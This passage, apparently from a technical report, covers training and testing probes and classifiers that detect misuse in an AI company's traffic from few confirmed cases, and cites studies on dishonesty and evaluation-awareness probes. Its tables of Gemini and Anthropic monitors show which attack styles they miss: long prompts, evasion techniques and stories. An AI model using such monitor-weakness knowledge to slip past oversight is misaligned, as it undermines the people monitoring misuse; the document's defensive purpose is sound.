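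In *A statistical theory of overfitting for imbalanced classification*, Lyu, Zhou and Zhong (2025) model each class as a cloud of points around its own centre, with one class rarer than the other. The clouds overlap, so no classifier can be right about every new case. With enough features, a linear classifier can still separate the training cases perfectly by fitting chance differences between them.

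The scores of new cases in each class follow a bell curve. The scores of the training cases follow the same curve, except that training pushes any score that would have fallen on the wrong side of the boundary, or too close to it, out to a fixed margin. This affects the rare class more because its curve lies closer to the boundary. In a simulation with 10,000 points, 4,000 features and a rare class of 15%, training pushed more than half of the rare class's scores to the margin. Lyu and colleagues found the same pattern in film reviews with a rare class of 2%, and their presentation also shows it in a probe that uses the activations of Llama-3-8B-Instruct to separate truthful from false answers.

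A probe trained on the company's three confirmed conversations would give all three high scores, but this would be no evidence that it would also give a fourth a high score. With the default threshold, the share of new rare cases that the classifier misses approaches 100% as the class becomes rarer.

Part of this problem is easy to correct. A linear classifier has a direction, which determines how it ranks cases, and an intercept, which sets the threshold. A common remedy for imbalance is to demand a wider margin for the rare class. Lyu and colleagues prove that when the training data are separable, this changes only the intercept. *Local data augmentation for imbalanced binary classification* (2026) reports nearly the same result for logistic regression with a reweighted loss. Sakho, Malherbe and Scornet (2026), in *Weighting-Based Strategies for Classification*, prove that weighted and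 unweighted training perform identically in the limit, apart from a shift in the threshold, although weighting helped on some complex datasets they constructed.

Reweighting may not even move the threshold if training continues until the model fits every label. Mor and Carmon (2025), in *An Analytical Model for Overparameterized Learning Under Class Imbalance*, note that reweighting has little effect in this case and recommend adjusting the margins or the intercept instead. Reweighting can still help a model that does not yet fit every label. *Thumb on the Scale* (2025) retrained the last layer of a network on 20 photographs, only one or two of them from the rarer class. The results were noisy, but a suitable weight produced a more balanced classifier.

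For a linear probe, then, the extra weight on missed harm described in the previous section may do little more than lower the threshold, which the company can do itself after training. It cannot fix a poor direction afterwards, because a poor direction puts the wrong conversations at the top of the ranking.

Lyu and colleagues also show when the direction is good enough. Let s be the squared distance from each class's centre to the midpoint between the two, measured in units of the spread within a class. Let p be the number of features and n₊ the number of rare cases in the training data. Their conditions for a very rare class then amount to the following:

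- If s is well above p/n₊, the default threshold works.
- If s is between √(p/n₊) and p/n₊, the classifier misses almost every rare case at the default threshold but does well at a better one.
- If s is below √(p/n₊), no threshold does better than guessing.

These are limits for very large datasets, so the boundaries are only rough. With 4,000 features, √(p/n₊) is about 4.5 for 200 positives and about 37 for three, so with three positives the classes would have to be much further apart before the probe could learn anything. The number of negatives does not appear in the conditions, which suggests that extra negatives have limited benefit.

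Overfitting also makes the scores less useful as probabilities. In simulations with 1,000 cases and 500 features, the average squared gap between the predicted probability and the actual frequency was 0.001 when the classes were equally common and 0.18 when the rare class made up 5%. Methods that need accurate probabilities, such as Elkan and Noto's estimate of the label frequency, would be unreliable with such scores.

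### Few positives and many negatives

Tyagi and Heimersheim (2025), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, tested whether plentiful negatives can make up for scarce positives. They first trained probes to recognise spam in the Enron-Spam email collection, using activations from Gemma-2-9b, a 9-billion-parameter language model. The second task was to recognise dishonest answers from a larger model, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, on the MASK benchmark. MASK uses neutral questions, such as when the Eiffel Tower was finished, to establish what a model believes, followed by prompts that pressure it to give a false answer.

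They compared balanced training, which used equal numbers of positives and negatives, with training that used all the available negatives (1,750 legitimate emails or 340 honest answers). The table gives the average change from using all the negatives, for the five types of probe with the highest AUROC. Recall is measured at a threshold that flags 1% of negatives. For the SMS rows, they trained the probes on emails and tested them on text messages.

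| Positives in training | Test data | Change in AUROC | Change in recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–10 | Enron-Spam | +0.045 | +0.093 |
| 1–10 | MASK | +0.055 | +0.034 |
| 1–10 | SMS spam | +0.012 | −0.031 |
| 50–150 | Enron-Spam | 0.000 | +0.015 |
| 50–150 | MASK | +0.007 | +0.041 |
| 50–150 | SMS spam | −0.011 | −0.059 |

The extra negatives helped most when there were ten positives or fewer. With 50 to 150, the gain in AUROC nearly disappeared. A simple kind of probe shows why both results are plausible. Suppose the probe scores conversations along the line from the average safe activation to the average harmful one. The random error in that line depends on the errors in both averages, and its variance is proportional to

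1/n₊ + 1/n₋

where n₋ is the number of negatives. With three positives and three negatives, the sum is 2/3. With three positives and 1,750 negatives it is about 1/3, the same as with six of each. Even an unlimited supply of negatives is therefore worth no more than doubling a balanced training set.

Suppose such a probe reads 100 independent features and the class centres are three standard deviations apart. With three positives, increasing the negatives from three to 1,750 raises the AUROC from 0.77 to 0.84. With 100 positives, increasing the negatives from 100 to 1,750 raises it only from 0.973 to 0.978, because both averages are already fairly accurate. Tyagi and Heimersheim's probes differ from this one in detail, but their gains follow a similar pattern.

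The gain did not carry over well to text messages. The extra negatives were all emails, so they may have taught the probes what legitimate Enron correspondence looks like, which helps little in judging text messages. A company should probably take its negatives from the traffic the probe will monitor. The type of probe also matters. Attention probes, which learn how much weight to give each word, had a lower AUROC with all the negatives and often reached high recall with balanced data.

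Tyagi and Heimersheim repeated the spam test with Qwen3 models of different sizes and found that probes on larger models often needed fewer positives. There were exceptions, such as on text messages, where the model with 1.7 billion parameters sometimes did better than the one with 4 billion.

They also used another language model, GPT-4o mini, to write artificial spam based on the real examples. For the five best probes, doubling the number of positives this way raised AUROC by 0.026 and recall by 0.104, about as much as doubling the real ones. Ten or twenty times as many generally made the probes worse.

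These tests were probably easier than finding a new kind of misuse. Tyagi and Heimersheim point out that spam is a simple concept for a modern language model. They also removed emails that the model misjudged when they asked it directly, so the tests left out the cases that were hard for the model. The results in the table are for the five best types of probe, which a team with three positives would have no reliable way to identify.

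### When nobody has checked the negatives

Tyagi and Heimersheim knew that their 1,750 negatives were legitimate emails. The company in the example has only unlabelled conversations to use as negatives, and treating them all as safe mislabels any harmful ones. If 0.08% of the pool is harmful, a random draw of 1,750 will contain 1.4 hidden positives on average, and about a quarter of such draws will contain none. A draw of 340, as in the MASK test, will contain 0.3 on average. The result for a handful of positives should therefore carry over to PU data almost unchanged if the negatives are drawn at random.

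However, few randomly drawn conversations resemble harmful ones. To give the probe a harder contrast, the company might keep only conversations that share vocabulary with the confirmed cases. If 5% of the conversations that pass this filter are harmful, 1,750 of them would include about 87 hidden positives, or 29 for each of the three confirmed cases.

The damage would depend on the probe, and the probe that compares averages would lose little. Under SCAR, the 87 hidden positives move the "safe" average 5% of the way towards the harmful one, which shortens the line between them without changing its direction. A probe that gives both classes equal total weight is similarly protected. Each confirmed case counts 583 times as much as each conversation labelled safe, so all 87 hidden positives together count for less than a sixth as much as one confirmed case. Tyagi and Heimersheim used this kind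 of weighting for their linear probes.

Neither argument helps if the probe has enough features to fit every label. It can then memorise the three confirmed conversations and give low scores to the 87 hidden ones. A penalty on large weights makes this less likely. Biased selection would make the problem worse, because the hidden positives would mostly be of the kinds that staff rarely confirm, and nearly all training examples of those kinds would be labelled "safe".

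*Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026), which uses data on people's movements to look for illicit massage businesses, handles hidden positives with a method called PU bagging. The method draws as many unlabelled cases as there are confirmed positives, treats them as negatives, trains a classifier, and repeats this many times with new draws. Each case's final score is its average across all the classifiers. With 200 confirmed cases and a pool that is 5% positive, almost every draw would contain several hidden positives, though they would be only about 5% of the draw. With three confirmed cases, 86% of the draws would contain none. Averaging reduces the noise from the choice of negatives, but it can't reduce the noise from the positives, because every classifier is trained on the same three.

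Harmful conversations are common enough in this pool that the company could also find more by reading a sample. Sixty conversations would contain three harmful ones on average, so about two hours of reading would double the number of confirmed cases. The other 57 would be verified safe conversations that resemble harmful ones.

### Why some kinds of harm need more examples

In *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, Wu and Wei (2026) provide evidence that a handful of examples is not enough for hard tasks. Probes come close to a perfect score on many public safety datasets with only 32 labels, often because the words alone reveal the answer. Wu and Wei therefore built six harder datasets from pairs of texts that differ only in the part that decides the label. In one pair, the harmful request asks which printer can produce twenty-pound notes that could pass as real, and the harmless one asks about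 stage money.

They trained probes on 20 language models, with between 32 and a million labels divided equally between the two classes. With few labels, every model in the Qwen2.5 family was close to guessing on the task of judging whether a statement is true. As they added labels, the error (one minus AUROC) fell towards a floor that was lower for larger models. The fitted curve for each model has the form:

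error = floor + (0.5 − floor) × D₀ / (D + D₀)

The probe needed 8,200 labels to make half of its possible improvement for the model with 0.5 billion parameters, but only 240 for the one with 72 billion. With a million labels, its error for the larger model was 0.056.

If the company's task were this hard, these curves imply that training on its 200 confirmed conversations and 200 safe ones would give an AUROC of about 0.78 with the largest model and barely above 0.5 with the smallest. Extending the curve down to three conversations of each kind gives 0.51 even for the largest model. Newer models may need fewer labels, since the constant that governs the number required was 400 for the Qwen3.5 family and 3,400 for Qwen2.5.

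These results mostly come from a probe that reads every layer of the model at every token. A simpler probe, which reads one layer at the end of the text, came close to its best performance with fewer labels, but the larger probe performed better when labels were plentiful. A simple probe is therefore a better starting point for a team with few positives.

Checkervarty (2026), in *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs*, found a more hopeful result for a single kind of conversation. He trained probes to recognise high-stakes situations, replies that could injure someone, and replies that follow the user's instructions. Each task included four to six kinds of conversation. For a typical kind, 7 to 11 synthetic examples of that kind, half of them positive, achieved half of the possible gain. With real examples, it took 9 to 17.

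How well probes generalised from one kind of example to another depended on the task. Probes trained without any examples of the kind being tested still achieved 95% of the gain for high-stakes situations, 90% for harmful replies and two-thirds for instruction-following. This is why cutting the training set from 590 examples to 80 lowered AUROC by only a few hundredths on the first two tasks but by up to 0.21 on the third. Real examples transferred less well. A probe trained on one kind of harmful reply had an AUROC of 0.75 on the other kinds.

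Three confirmed conversations may thus be enough to start finding one recognisable kind of misuse, particularly if the model represents it clearly, but they are a poor basis for finding misuse in general. Checkervarty cites *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), which describes Google's probes for detecting misuse of its models, for the finding that broad generalisation required diverse training data. Dual-use conversations are probably closer to Wu and Wei's matched pairs, where a classifier would still make many mistakes even with 200 positives.

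Too few kinds of example can also teach a probe the wrong concept. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (2026) studies probes meant to detect whether a language model is processing a test or a real request. A probe trained on a single contrast between the two relied on formatting. It marked real requests as tests when they looked like benchmark questions, and missed tests written in a casual style. A probe learned the intended distinction when its training examples varied format independently of purpose. If the company's three confirmed conversations all came from one user, a probe might learn his writing style instead of what he was trying to do. Adding negatives from other users would not prevent this, because his style would still distinguish the positives from the negatives.

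### Adding labelled cases from deployment

A team with few confirmed cases can train its classifier on artificial examples first. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) trained a probe on about 8,000 artificial examples, then continued training it on a small number of labelled examples from the kind of data it would be used on. The probe used activations from Llama-3.3-70B to detect conversations in which a mistake could do serious harm, such as requests for medical advice.

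McKenzie and colleagues report that a probe trained only on artificial examples had an average AUROC of 0.91. Adding 32 labelled deployment examples raised it to 0.94, and adding 256 raised it above 0.97, better than asking Llama-3.3-70B itself. A probe trained only on a few deployment examples did much worse. Even with 256, starting from the artificial data helped.

The probe performed less well at low false positive rates. Before it had any deployment examples, it caught 43% of high-stakes cases at a false positive rate of 1%, compared with 55% for the best language model. Individual words could also change its rating. It rated a message about collecting a food delivery through an emergency exit as high-stakes, but not when McKenzie and colleagues removed the word "emergency".

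Half of the added examples were high-stakes, so a set of 32 contained 16 positives and a set of 256 contained 128. Sixteen positives are easy to find for a common type of conversation, but if only 0.1% of conversations are harmful, someone would have to read about 16,000 random conversations to find that many. The company with 200 confirmed cases has enough positives to try this, but the company with three does not.

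The other half were verified low-stakes examples from the same sources, such as medical transcripts. If the company used 128 random unlabelled conversations instead, the chance that any of them was harmful would be only about 10%, but few would resemble its confirmed cases. To get a comparable set, staff would have to pick out conversations that look harmful and read them until they had 128 safe ones, which would take a little over four hours if nearly all were safe.

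## Adding artificial positives

When real harmful cases are scarce, developers often write examples themselves or have a language model write them. They have little choice for the worst kinds of misuse. For example, a company that wants to detect requests for help with biological weapons hopes never to have 200 confirmed ones. Deshpande, Giyahchi and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering for Synthetic Data Generation*, point out that safety training makes the shortage worse, because a safer model produces fewer bad responses for a classifier to learn from.

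### What artificial positives change

If the company trained on 10,000 artificial positives and 10,000 random conversations from the pool, with all the random ones labelled safe, only about eight of the "safe" labels would be wrong, so the hidden positives would do almost no harm in training. However, the artificial conversations may not resemble the real ones. Their mix depends on the instructions and on what the generating model tends to write, while the mix of confirmed cases depends on what users reported and reviewers noticed.

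The company can sometimes use this to its advantage. In the example with two languages, staff have confirmed 180 harmful conversations in English and 20 in other languages. Translating 160 of the English ones would give 180 of each, which matches the even split in the traffic. But translation can't provide examples of harm that occurs only in other languages, such as a scam built around a local payment system. Translation may also leave traces in the text, and if every translated conversation in the training data is harmful, the classifier may learn to flag translated text. The company should therefore translate some random conversations from the pool as well.

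Artificial positives don't help estimate how common harm is, because they don't come from the traffic. In the earlier example of blatant and veiled harm, best bin estimation got the correct prior of 0.001 because half of the confirmed cases were blatant, the same share as in all harm. If 90% of the artificial conversations were blatant, using them in place of the confirmed cases would give an estimate of 0.00056.

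In the unbiased risk, πH₊ + T₋ − πH₋, the company should use artificial positives only in H₊, where they change how much weight training gives each kind of harm. The last term corrects for the harmful conversations in the traffic. The artificial ones were never in the traffic, so including them in H₋ would subtract losses that T₋ doesn't contain, and training would push up the scores of anything that looked artificial. If they are left out of H₋, the estimate of the loss on safe conversations still depends only on real data.

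### Ways of making them

The simplest method is to describe a kind of harm to a language model and ask for examples. *Granite Guardian* (2024), which describes an open safety classifier, used this method and then had models turn plain harmful requests into subtler ones. It also had models write harmless requests that look harmful, such as questions that use a violent word figuratively.

A single model may keep producing the same few ideas. *Improving Generalization on Cybersecurity Tasks with Multi-Modal Contrastive Learning* (2026) describes a set of 11,000 artificial web attacks in 11 categories, generated by three models from different companies. The researchers used this set and a private set of real attacks to test their classifier on unfamiliar data.

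Rewriting real cases keeps the examples closer to actual misuse, but it can remove the harm. In *Understanding LLM Behavior When Encountering User-Supplied Harmful Content in Harmless Tasks* (2026), a model rewrote 200 posts that OpenAI's moderation tool had flagged as harmful, and the tool flagged only 184 of the new versions. Without the second check, 8% of the labels might have been wrong. Rewriting also copies the selection bias of the originals. Ten versions of each of the company's 200 conversations would make 2,000 positives, but 90% of them would still be in English. This may partly explain why large numbers of artificial copies generally made Tyagi and Heimersheim's probes worse.

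A team with no real cases can start from a written policy. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes how Anthropic did this for chemical weapons. The researchers listed the kinds of content to block and the kinds to allow. A model without the usual safety training wrote requests in each category, along with harmful and harmless replies, and another model removed any refusals. The researchers then varied the examples by paraphrasing and translating them and by applying known techniques for evading safeguards. More training data and more kinds of variation generally improved the classifiers.

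The list of allowed content was important. Adding artificial harmless examples to a fixed set of ordinary ones raised robustness, the share of attacks caught at a fixed limit on false positives, by over 40%. This method gives a PU team safe conversations that look harmful, which the unlabelled pool can't easily provide. But the accuracy of the labels depends on the generator, and Sharma and colleagues left out one set of supposedly harmless examples because they were too similar to the harmful categories. The finished classifiers also made more errors on hard questions, wrongly flagging 26% of the chemistry questions in GPQA, a test for experts, compared with 1.5% of those in MMLU, a broad exam-style test.

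### Steering a model towards the harmful class

Activation steering works on a model's internal state instead of its instructions. The developer runs examples with and without some trait through the model and finds the direction in which their activations differ. Adding that direction to the activations while the model writes makes the trait more likely to appear:

h ← h + λv

Here h is the internal state, v is the direction and λ sets the strength.

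Deshpande and colleagues tested whether text made this way is useful for training classifiers. They chose four traits: hallucination (false statements), sycophancy (agreeing with the user regardless of the facts), unfaithfulness (claims that a supplied document doesn't support) and toxicity. They steered the 7- and 32-billion-parameter versions of OLMo-2 and found the steering direction in four ways. Two used the difference between the average activations, one rescaling it to a standard length and the other leaving it as it was. The third used logistic regression, and the fourth used recursive feature machines, which learn which combinations of activations matter.

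For the classifier tests, they used only the smaller model, which had given the better balance of results. They replaced all the real bad responses in each training set with artificial ones, kept the real good responses, trained a classifier based on Mistral-7B, and tested it on real good and bad responses. For comparison, they also trained classifiers on the original data and on bad responses obtained by prompting.

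The table gives the AUROC on the test data. The fourth column shows the best result for each trait from 28 runs that steered all layers of the model. The last column shows the test result for whichever of those runs did best on separate validation data, since a developer would have to choose a run that way.

| Trait | Real positives | Prompting | Steering, best on test | Steering, chosen on validation |
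|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | 0.998 | 0.989 | 0.991 | 0.988 |
| Sycophancy | 0.944 | 0.739 | 0.781 | 0.771 |
| Unfaithfulness | 0.768 | 0.620 | 0.697 | 0.687 |
| Toxicity | 0.926 | 0.836 | 0.814 | 0.814 |

Deshpande and colleagues conclude that steering beats prompting on three of the four traits, but they compare the best of 28 steering runs with a single prompting run. When the steering run is chosen on validation data, steering wins clearly on two traits, loses on toxicity and is just behind on hallucination, where every good method is close to perfect. Most steering settings did worse than prompting. Steering beat prompting in 41 of 136 runs, made up of 29 of the 112 that steered all layers and, by their count, 12 of the 24 that steered one layer towards unfaithfulness.

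Real positives worked better than either kind of artificial positive on all four traits, by a large margin on sycophancy. One possible reason is that OLMo wrote all the artificial bad responses but none of the good ones, so the classifier could partly succeed in training by recognising OLMo's style. Anthropic's method reduces this risk by generating examples of both classes.

The steering strength, λ, mattered a great deal. With the plain difference of averages, raising λ from 0.4 to 1.0 lowered the classifier's AUROC on hallucination from 0.988 to 0.645. Stronger steering usually made the trait more obvious, but it also made the responses less coherent and more alike. Deshpande and colleagues measured this similarity partly by compressing all the responses together, since repetitive text compresses further. By this measure, diversity fell as λ rose in seven of the eight combinations of trait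 and model.

On all four traits, the runs whose examples showed the trait most obviously tended to produce worse classifiers. A score combining obviousness with coherence had almost no correlation with AUROC for unfaithfulness (−0.05) or toxicity (0.08). Adding a measure of phrase variety raised these correlations to 0.27 and 0.43. Deshpande and colleagues recommend this three-part score for choosing settings. It correlated positively with AUROC on every trait, but only modestly, and coherence alone did better on three traits, with correlations of 0.60 to 0.88. But coherence isn't a safe guide either, because its correlation on sycophancy was −0.69.

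The company in the example would find steering hard to use in this form. Deshpande and colleagues used 228 labelled positives, more than the company has, and as many labelled negatives to find the direction and tune the settings for each trait. They mention earlier findings that a handful of pairs can be enough to find a direction, but they didn't test this. The company would also want to add artificial positives to its real ones rather than replace them. Deshpande and colleagues avoided that design because adding even poor artificial data to the original data gave about the same AUROC as the original data alone. Their original sets had between 681 and 1,500 positives, so a team with only 200, or three, might gain more from adding artificial ones.

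### How these classifiers do on unfamiliar data

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* reports how often Google's probes missed requests for help with cyberattacks. The training data combined short attacks curated by security experts with artificial conversations that become malicious over several turns. The table gives the share of attacks that three probes missed. The first averages its score over the whole prompt, the second learns how much weight to give each word, and the third uses the highest score of any short stretch of text. Google's researchers chose the third for further experiments.

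| Attacks in the test | Similar kind in training? | Average | Weighted | Highest stretch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short, curated by experts | Yes | 13.7% | 10.0% | 8.6% |
| Several turns, artificial | Yes | 63.3% | 35.9% | 26.3% |
| Hidden in very long prompts | No | 99.1% | 87.9% | 3.0% |
| Altered with known evasion techniques | No | 70.5% | 2.4% | 2.4% |
| Rewritten as stories | No | 47.6% | 43.4% | 42.5% |

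The three probes performed fairly similarly on short attacks. On long prompts, the averaging probe missed almost everything, because one harmful request has little effect on an average over hundreds of thousands of words. Training the weighted probe on artificial long prompts cut its miss rate from 87.9% to 1.3% but made training cost 22 times as much. The third probe avoided most of these misses without training on any long examples.

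Training on more examples doesn't always close the gap. All three probes had trained on artificial conversations with several turns, but even the best missed a quarter of new conversations of this kind. Stories were harder still, and Gemini 2.5 Flash, a full language model given the same prompts to judge, missed 21% of them. The unfamiliar attacks were mostly artificial too, so the miss rates may be different for real attackers. These findings informed the probes that Google has deployed.

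Cunningham, Peng and colleagues at Anthropic came closer to a test on real attacks in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*. They looked for low-compute ways to detect requests about biological weapons, and trained on about 70,000 prompts, half of them harmful, all written by Claude models from a policy. The harmful test prompts were about 4,000 artificial ones, some altered in ways absent from training, and 2,500 that human red-teamers had used against an earlier system.

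A probe that followed a running average of the score through the prompt added almost no computation and did about as well as a separate classifier 2% of the size of the main model. Retraining only the last layer of the main model did slightly better than a separate classifier that took a quarter as much compute to run as the main model. The red-teamers had not attacked these monitors directly, and might have found weaknesses if they had. The test also used only the 2,500 prompts whose replies an existing classifier had judged harmful. It therefore left out attacks whose harmful replies that classifier had missed, which could make the results look better than they should.

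The partly retrained models had a much higher loss on data like the training data than fully trained models that did equally well on the test. A team that compared them by their loss on held-out artificial examples would have rejected a monitor that worked and took little compute.

Anthropic later used the approach in a system that monitors real traffic. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, trained a probe on artificial data and tested it on about 7,000 exchanges with human red-teamers. About 1.4% of attacks succeeded. The probe may have missed a larger share of harmful exchanges, because some attacks fail even without a classifier. The full system, which sends suspicious exchanges from a probe to a larger classifier, flagged 0.05% of queries in a month of trials on real traffic. False alarms therefore made up at most 0.05% of queries, but this figure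 doesn't measure how much harm the system missed. The researchers suggest that training data closer to real traffic could improve the system.

### Testing on real cases

Deshpande and colleagues advise validating any detector trained on steered text against an independent set of real harmful content before using it. The company in the example could set aside half of its 200 confirmed conversations for this test before generating anything, with each kind of harm represented. It would use only the other half as sources for rewriting or as examples in prompts, because training on rewritten copies of test cases could inflate the test results. For the same reason, all the conversations from one user should go in the same half.

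The company would then train one classifier on the 100 remaining real positives, one on the artificial positives and one on both. It would set each classifier's threshold to flag the same share of fresh traffic, say 1%, so that none could catch more cases simply by flagging more traffic. It would then count how many of the 100 test cases each classifier caught, separately for each kind of harm.

The separate counts matter because the total can improve even when the classifier gets worse. Suppose the test set has 90 conversations in English and 10 in other languages, and the artificial positives are mostly in English.

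| Test cases caught | Real positives only | Real and artificial |
|---|---|---|
| English (90) | 63 | 78 |
| Other languages (10) | 5 | 2 |
| Total (100) | 68 | 80 |

The total rises from 68% to 80%, but true recall falls from 60% to 53% because half of all the harm in the traffic is in other languages. The company couldn't be sure of this from ten cases, because three changed results would all go in the same direction a quarter of the time by chance. The drop would still be a good reason to confirm more cases in other languages before using the new classifier.

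The company could also use its generator to write safe conversations on ordinary subjects. If the classifier flagged these much more often than similar conversations from real users, it would probably have learned to flag the generator's style.

A team with no confirmed cases can't run the main check, and attacks by human red-teamers are the nearest substitute for those cases. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues tested their probe only on exchanges from people who had contributed nothing to the training data. This is a stricter test than holding out single exchanges, since one person's attacks are likely to resemble each other.

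## Measuring the classifier without confirmed negatives

The company has trained a classifier and picked a trial threshold, and now wants to know what share of the harm the classifier catches (recall) and what share of its flags are correct (precision). It can estimate recall from its confirmed cases, but precision also depends on π, which it may know only roughly.

### Recall from held-out cases

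If the company kept 50 of its 200 confirmed conversations out of training and the classifier flags 40 of them, the estimated recall is 80%. Bekker and Davis note that this estimate is valid under SCAR, because the confirmed cases are then a fair sample of all positives. With 50 cases, the 95% interval runs from about 67% to 89%. If staff confirm some kinds of harm more often than others, the true recall can be well outside that interval, as in the example with two languages.

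Cross-validation would let the company test on all 200 confirmed conversations. It would split them into five groups of 40 and train five classifiers, testing each on the group it had not seen. If they caught 160 of the 200, the interval would narrow to between 74% and 85%. The five classifiers may score on different scales, so the company should set each threshold to flag the same share of traffic. *Evaluating the Predictive Performance of Positive-Unlabelled Classifiers* (Saunders and Freitas, 2022) also uses five groups in its published test datasets, rather than the more usual ten, because ten would leave too few positives in each group for some datasets.

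### Precision and the prior

Suppose the same threshold flags 0.2% of fresh traffic, or 2,000 conversations in a million. The correct flags make up π × recall of all traffic, so:

precision = π × recall / share flagged

| π | Estimated precision |
|---|---|
| 0.0002 | 8% |
| 0.001 | 40% |
| 0.0029 | 116% |

The first and last values of π are the ends of the interval from an audit that finds three harmful conversations in 3,000. Setting π to 0.0029 gives a precision of 116%, which is impossible. If recall is 80%, π cannot exceed 0.002/0.8, or 0.0025. But if recall is 67%, the limit rises to about 0.0030, and π could be 0.0029. *Recovering True Classifier Performance in Positive-Unlabeled Learning* (Jain, White and Radivojac, 2017) gives the same formula for precision and points out that an impossible estimate, such as an AUROC above 1, can mean that an assumption behind the analysis is false.

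The company should not estimate π from the same classifier's scores. Best bin estimation calculates the ratio of the share of conversations flagged to the recall at each threshold, then reports one of those ratios as π. Putting that π into the precision formula gives exactly 100% at the threshold it came from, however many safe conversations score above it. Estimating π from a random audit avoids this circularity.

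The share of cases flagged should be measured on traffic that the classifier did not train on. Training lowers the scores of the unlabelled cases it uses, so the classifier would flag a smaller share of them than of new traffic, and its precision would look too high.

The false positive rate is much easier to pin down. Jain and colleagues' formula for it is:

false positive rate = (share flagged − π × recall) / (1 − π)

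This gives a false positive rate of 0.12% if π is 0.001 and 0.18% if π is 0.0002. The company can therefore be fairly sure that it wrongly flags fewer than one in 500 safe conversations, but it still doesn't know whether most of its flags are right.

Staff could also estimate precision by reading some of the flagged conversations. Reading 100 takes a little over three hours. If 40 were harmful, the estimate would be between 31% and 50%, whatever the prior. Saunders and Freitas say that checking even the top predictions is too expensive for the vast majority of PU tasks. That may be true where each check is a laboratory experiment.

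### Why AUROC hardly changes

AUROC compares positives with negatives, and the company has no confirmed negatives. It can instead compare each held-out confirmed conversation with random conversations from its traffic. With probability 1 − π the random conversation is safe, and the chance that the confirmed one scores higher is the true AUROC. With probability π the random conversation is also harmful. Under SCAR the two then come from the same distribution, so each is equally likely to score higher. Together these give:

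AUROC against traffic = (1 − π) × AUROC + π/2

If the true AUROC is 0.95 and half of all cases are positive (π = 0.5), the company will measure 0.725. If π is 0.001, it will measure just under 0.95. The measured value is too low by π × (AUROC − 0.5), which is at most 0.0005 when π is 0.001. With only 50 confirmed cases, the sampling error is about 0.02, more than forty times that difference.

Even an accurate AUROC is a poor guide to precision when harm is rare. If the false positive rate at the threshold doubles from 0.12% to 0.24% while recall stays at 80%, the AUROC can fall by only about 0.001. But false flags rise from 1,200 to 2,400 per million conversations, and precision falls from 40% to 25%.

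### Counting hidden positives as mistakes

A team can avoid choosing a value for π by treating every unlabelled case as negative in the test. *Assessing Binary Classifiers Using Only Positive and Unlabeled Data* (Claesen, De Smet and colleagues, 2015) describes this approach as common. In the company's original million conversations, the classifier flags 2,000, of which 800 are harmful. On average, staff have confirmed 160 of those 800. If the company counts the other 640 as mistakes, it will report a precision of 8% instead of 40%. Even if a perfect classifier flagged all 1,000 harmful conversations and nothing else, its precision would appear to be 20%.

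The 8% matches the first row of the earlier table because treating the pool as safe amounts to assuming that π is 0.0002. Under SCAR, apparent precision is always c times true precision, so the error doesn't change which of two classifiers has the higher precision. But it can reverse their order on measures that combine precision with recall. The table compares the company's classifier ("broad") with an invented one ("strict") that flags half as many conversations.

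| | Broad | Strict |
|---|---|---|
| Share of traffic flagged | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| Recall | 80% | 50% |
| True precision | 40% | 50% |
| Apparent precision | 8% | 10% |
| True F1 (scale of 0 to 1) | 0.53 | 0.50 |
| Apparent F1 | 0.15 | 0.17 |

The broad classifier has the better F1 score, even though the strict one appears to score higher. A team that tuned its classifier on the apparent score would catch less harm.

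Ramola, Jain and Radivojac (2019), in *Estimating classification accuracy in positive-unlabeled learning*, show how large these errors can be. They calculated the performance of a simple classifier on two overlapping bell curves. Of all cases, 30% were positive and 10% were labelled, with a quarter of the labels wrong. The best true F1 score was 0.77, but the best apparent score was 0.30. For the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is the correlation between the true and predicted classes, the figures were 0.66 and 0.22. The wrong labels account for part of each gap.

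Accuracy, by contrast, was overstated. The best true accuracy was 0.86, but the best apparent accuracy was 0.90, which a classifier could reach by flagging almost nothing, because the 90% of cases without labels were counted as negatives.

Ramola and colleagues prove that balanced accuracy (the average of recall and the share of negatives left unflagged) and the Matthews coefficient are safer measures. Both peak at the same threshold whether the team uses true labels or treats the unlabelled pool as negative. For any classifier better than guessing, the true value of each measure is at least as high as the apparent one. When harm is rare, the apparent balanced accuracy is also nearly correct, like AUROC, but the apparent Matthews coefficient is not. In the running example, the broad classifier has an apparent Matthews coefficient of 0.25 and a true one of 0.57.

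### Correcting the estimates

Jain and colleagues tested their corrections on 12 standard datasets with full labels. They hid most of the labels, measured performance against the unlabelled cases, applied the correction and compared the result with the true performance. The uncorrected AUROC was consistently too low, and the error in the uncorrected area under the precision–recall curve was much larger. Corrections that used the true share of positives worked very well. Corrections that used an estimated share did not do significantly worse overall, but their error grew as the estimate got further from the true share.

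Ramola and colleagues found much the same on 14 biomedical datasets with accuracy, balanced accuracy, F1 and the Matthews coefficient. The corrected figures matched the true performance almost perfectly when calculated with the true shares, and were generally slightly too high with estimated shares. Both groups used at most 10,000 unlabelled cases per dataset. At a prior of 0.001, 10,000 cases would contain only about ten positives, so these results are weak evidence about harm as rare as the company's.

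Claesen and colleagues prove that, for any ranking better than chance, assuming too many positives makes the corrected curves too favourable. Estimators of the prior, π, tend to overestimate it when safe cases resemble harmful ones. A team that corrects its results with such an overestimate will overstate its classifier's performance.

Both sets of corrections can also allow for mistakes among the confirmed cases. If a tenth of the company's confirmed conversations are actually safe, the share of confirmed cases flagged is:

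0.9 × recall + 0.1 × false positive rate

A measured figure of 80% would then mean a true recall of about 89%. This assumes the mislabelled conversations are typical safe ones, which the classifier almost never flags. But reviewers are more likely to mislabel safe conversations that look harmful. If the classifier flags those as often as it flags real harm, the original 80% was right and the correction introduces an error.

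Claesen and colleagues calculate bounds instead of a single corrected figure. They rank all cases by score and find the share of confirmed positives above each threshold, with a confidence band from repeated resampling. Under SCAR, about the same share of hidden positives should be above that threshold. Multiplying this share by the number of hidden positives estimates how many of the flagged unlabelled cases are true positives, and the rest are false positives. Repeating this for the highest and lowest plausible priors gives an upper and a lower curve.

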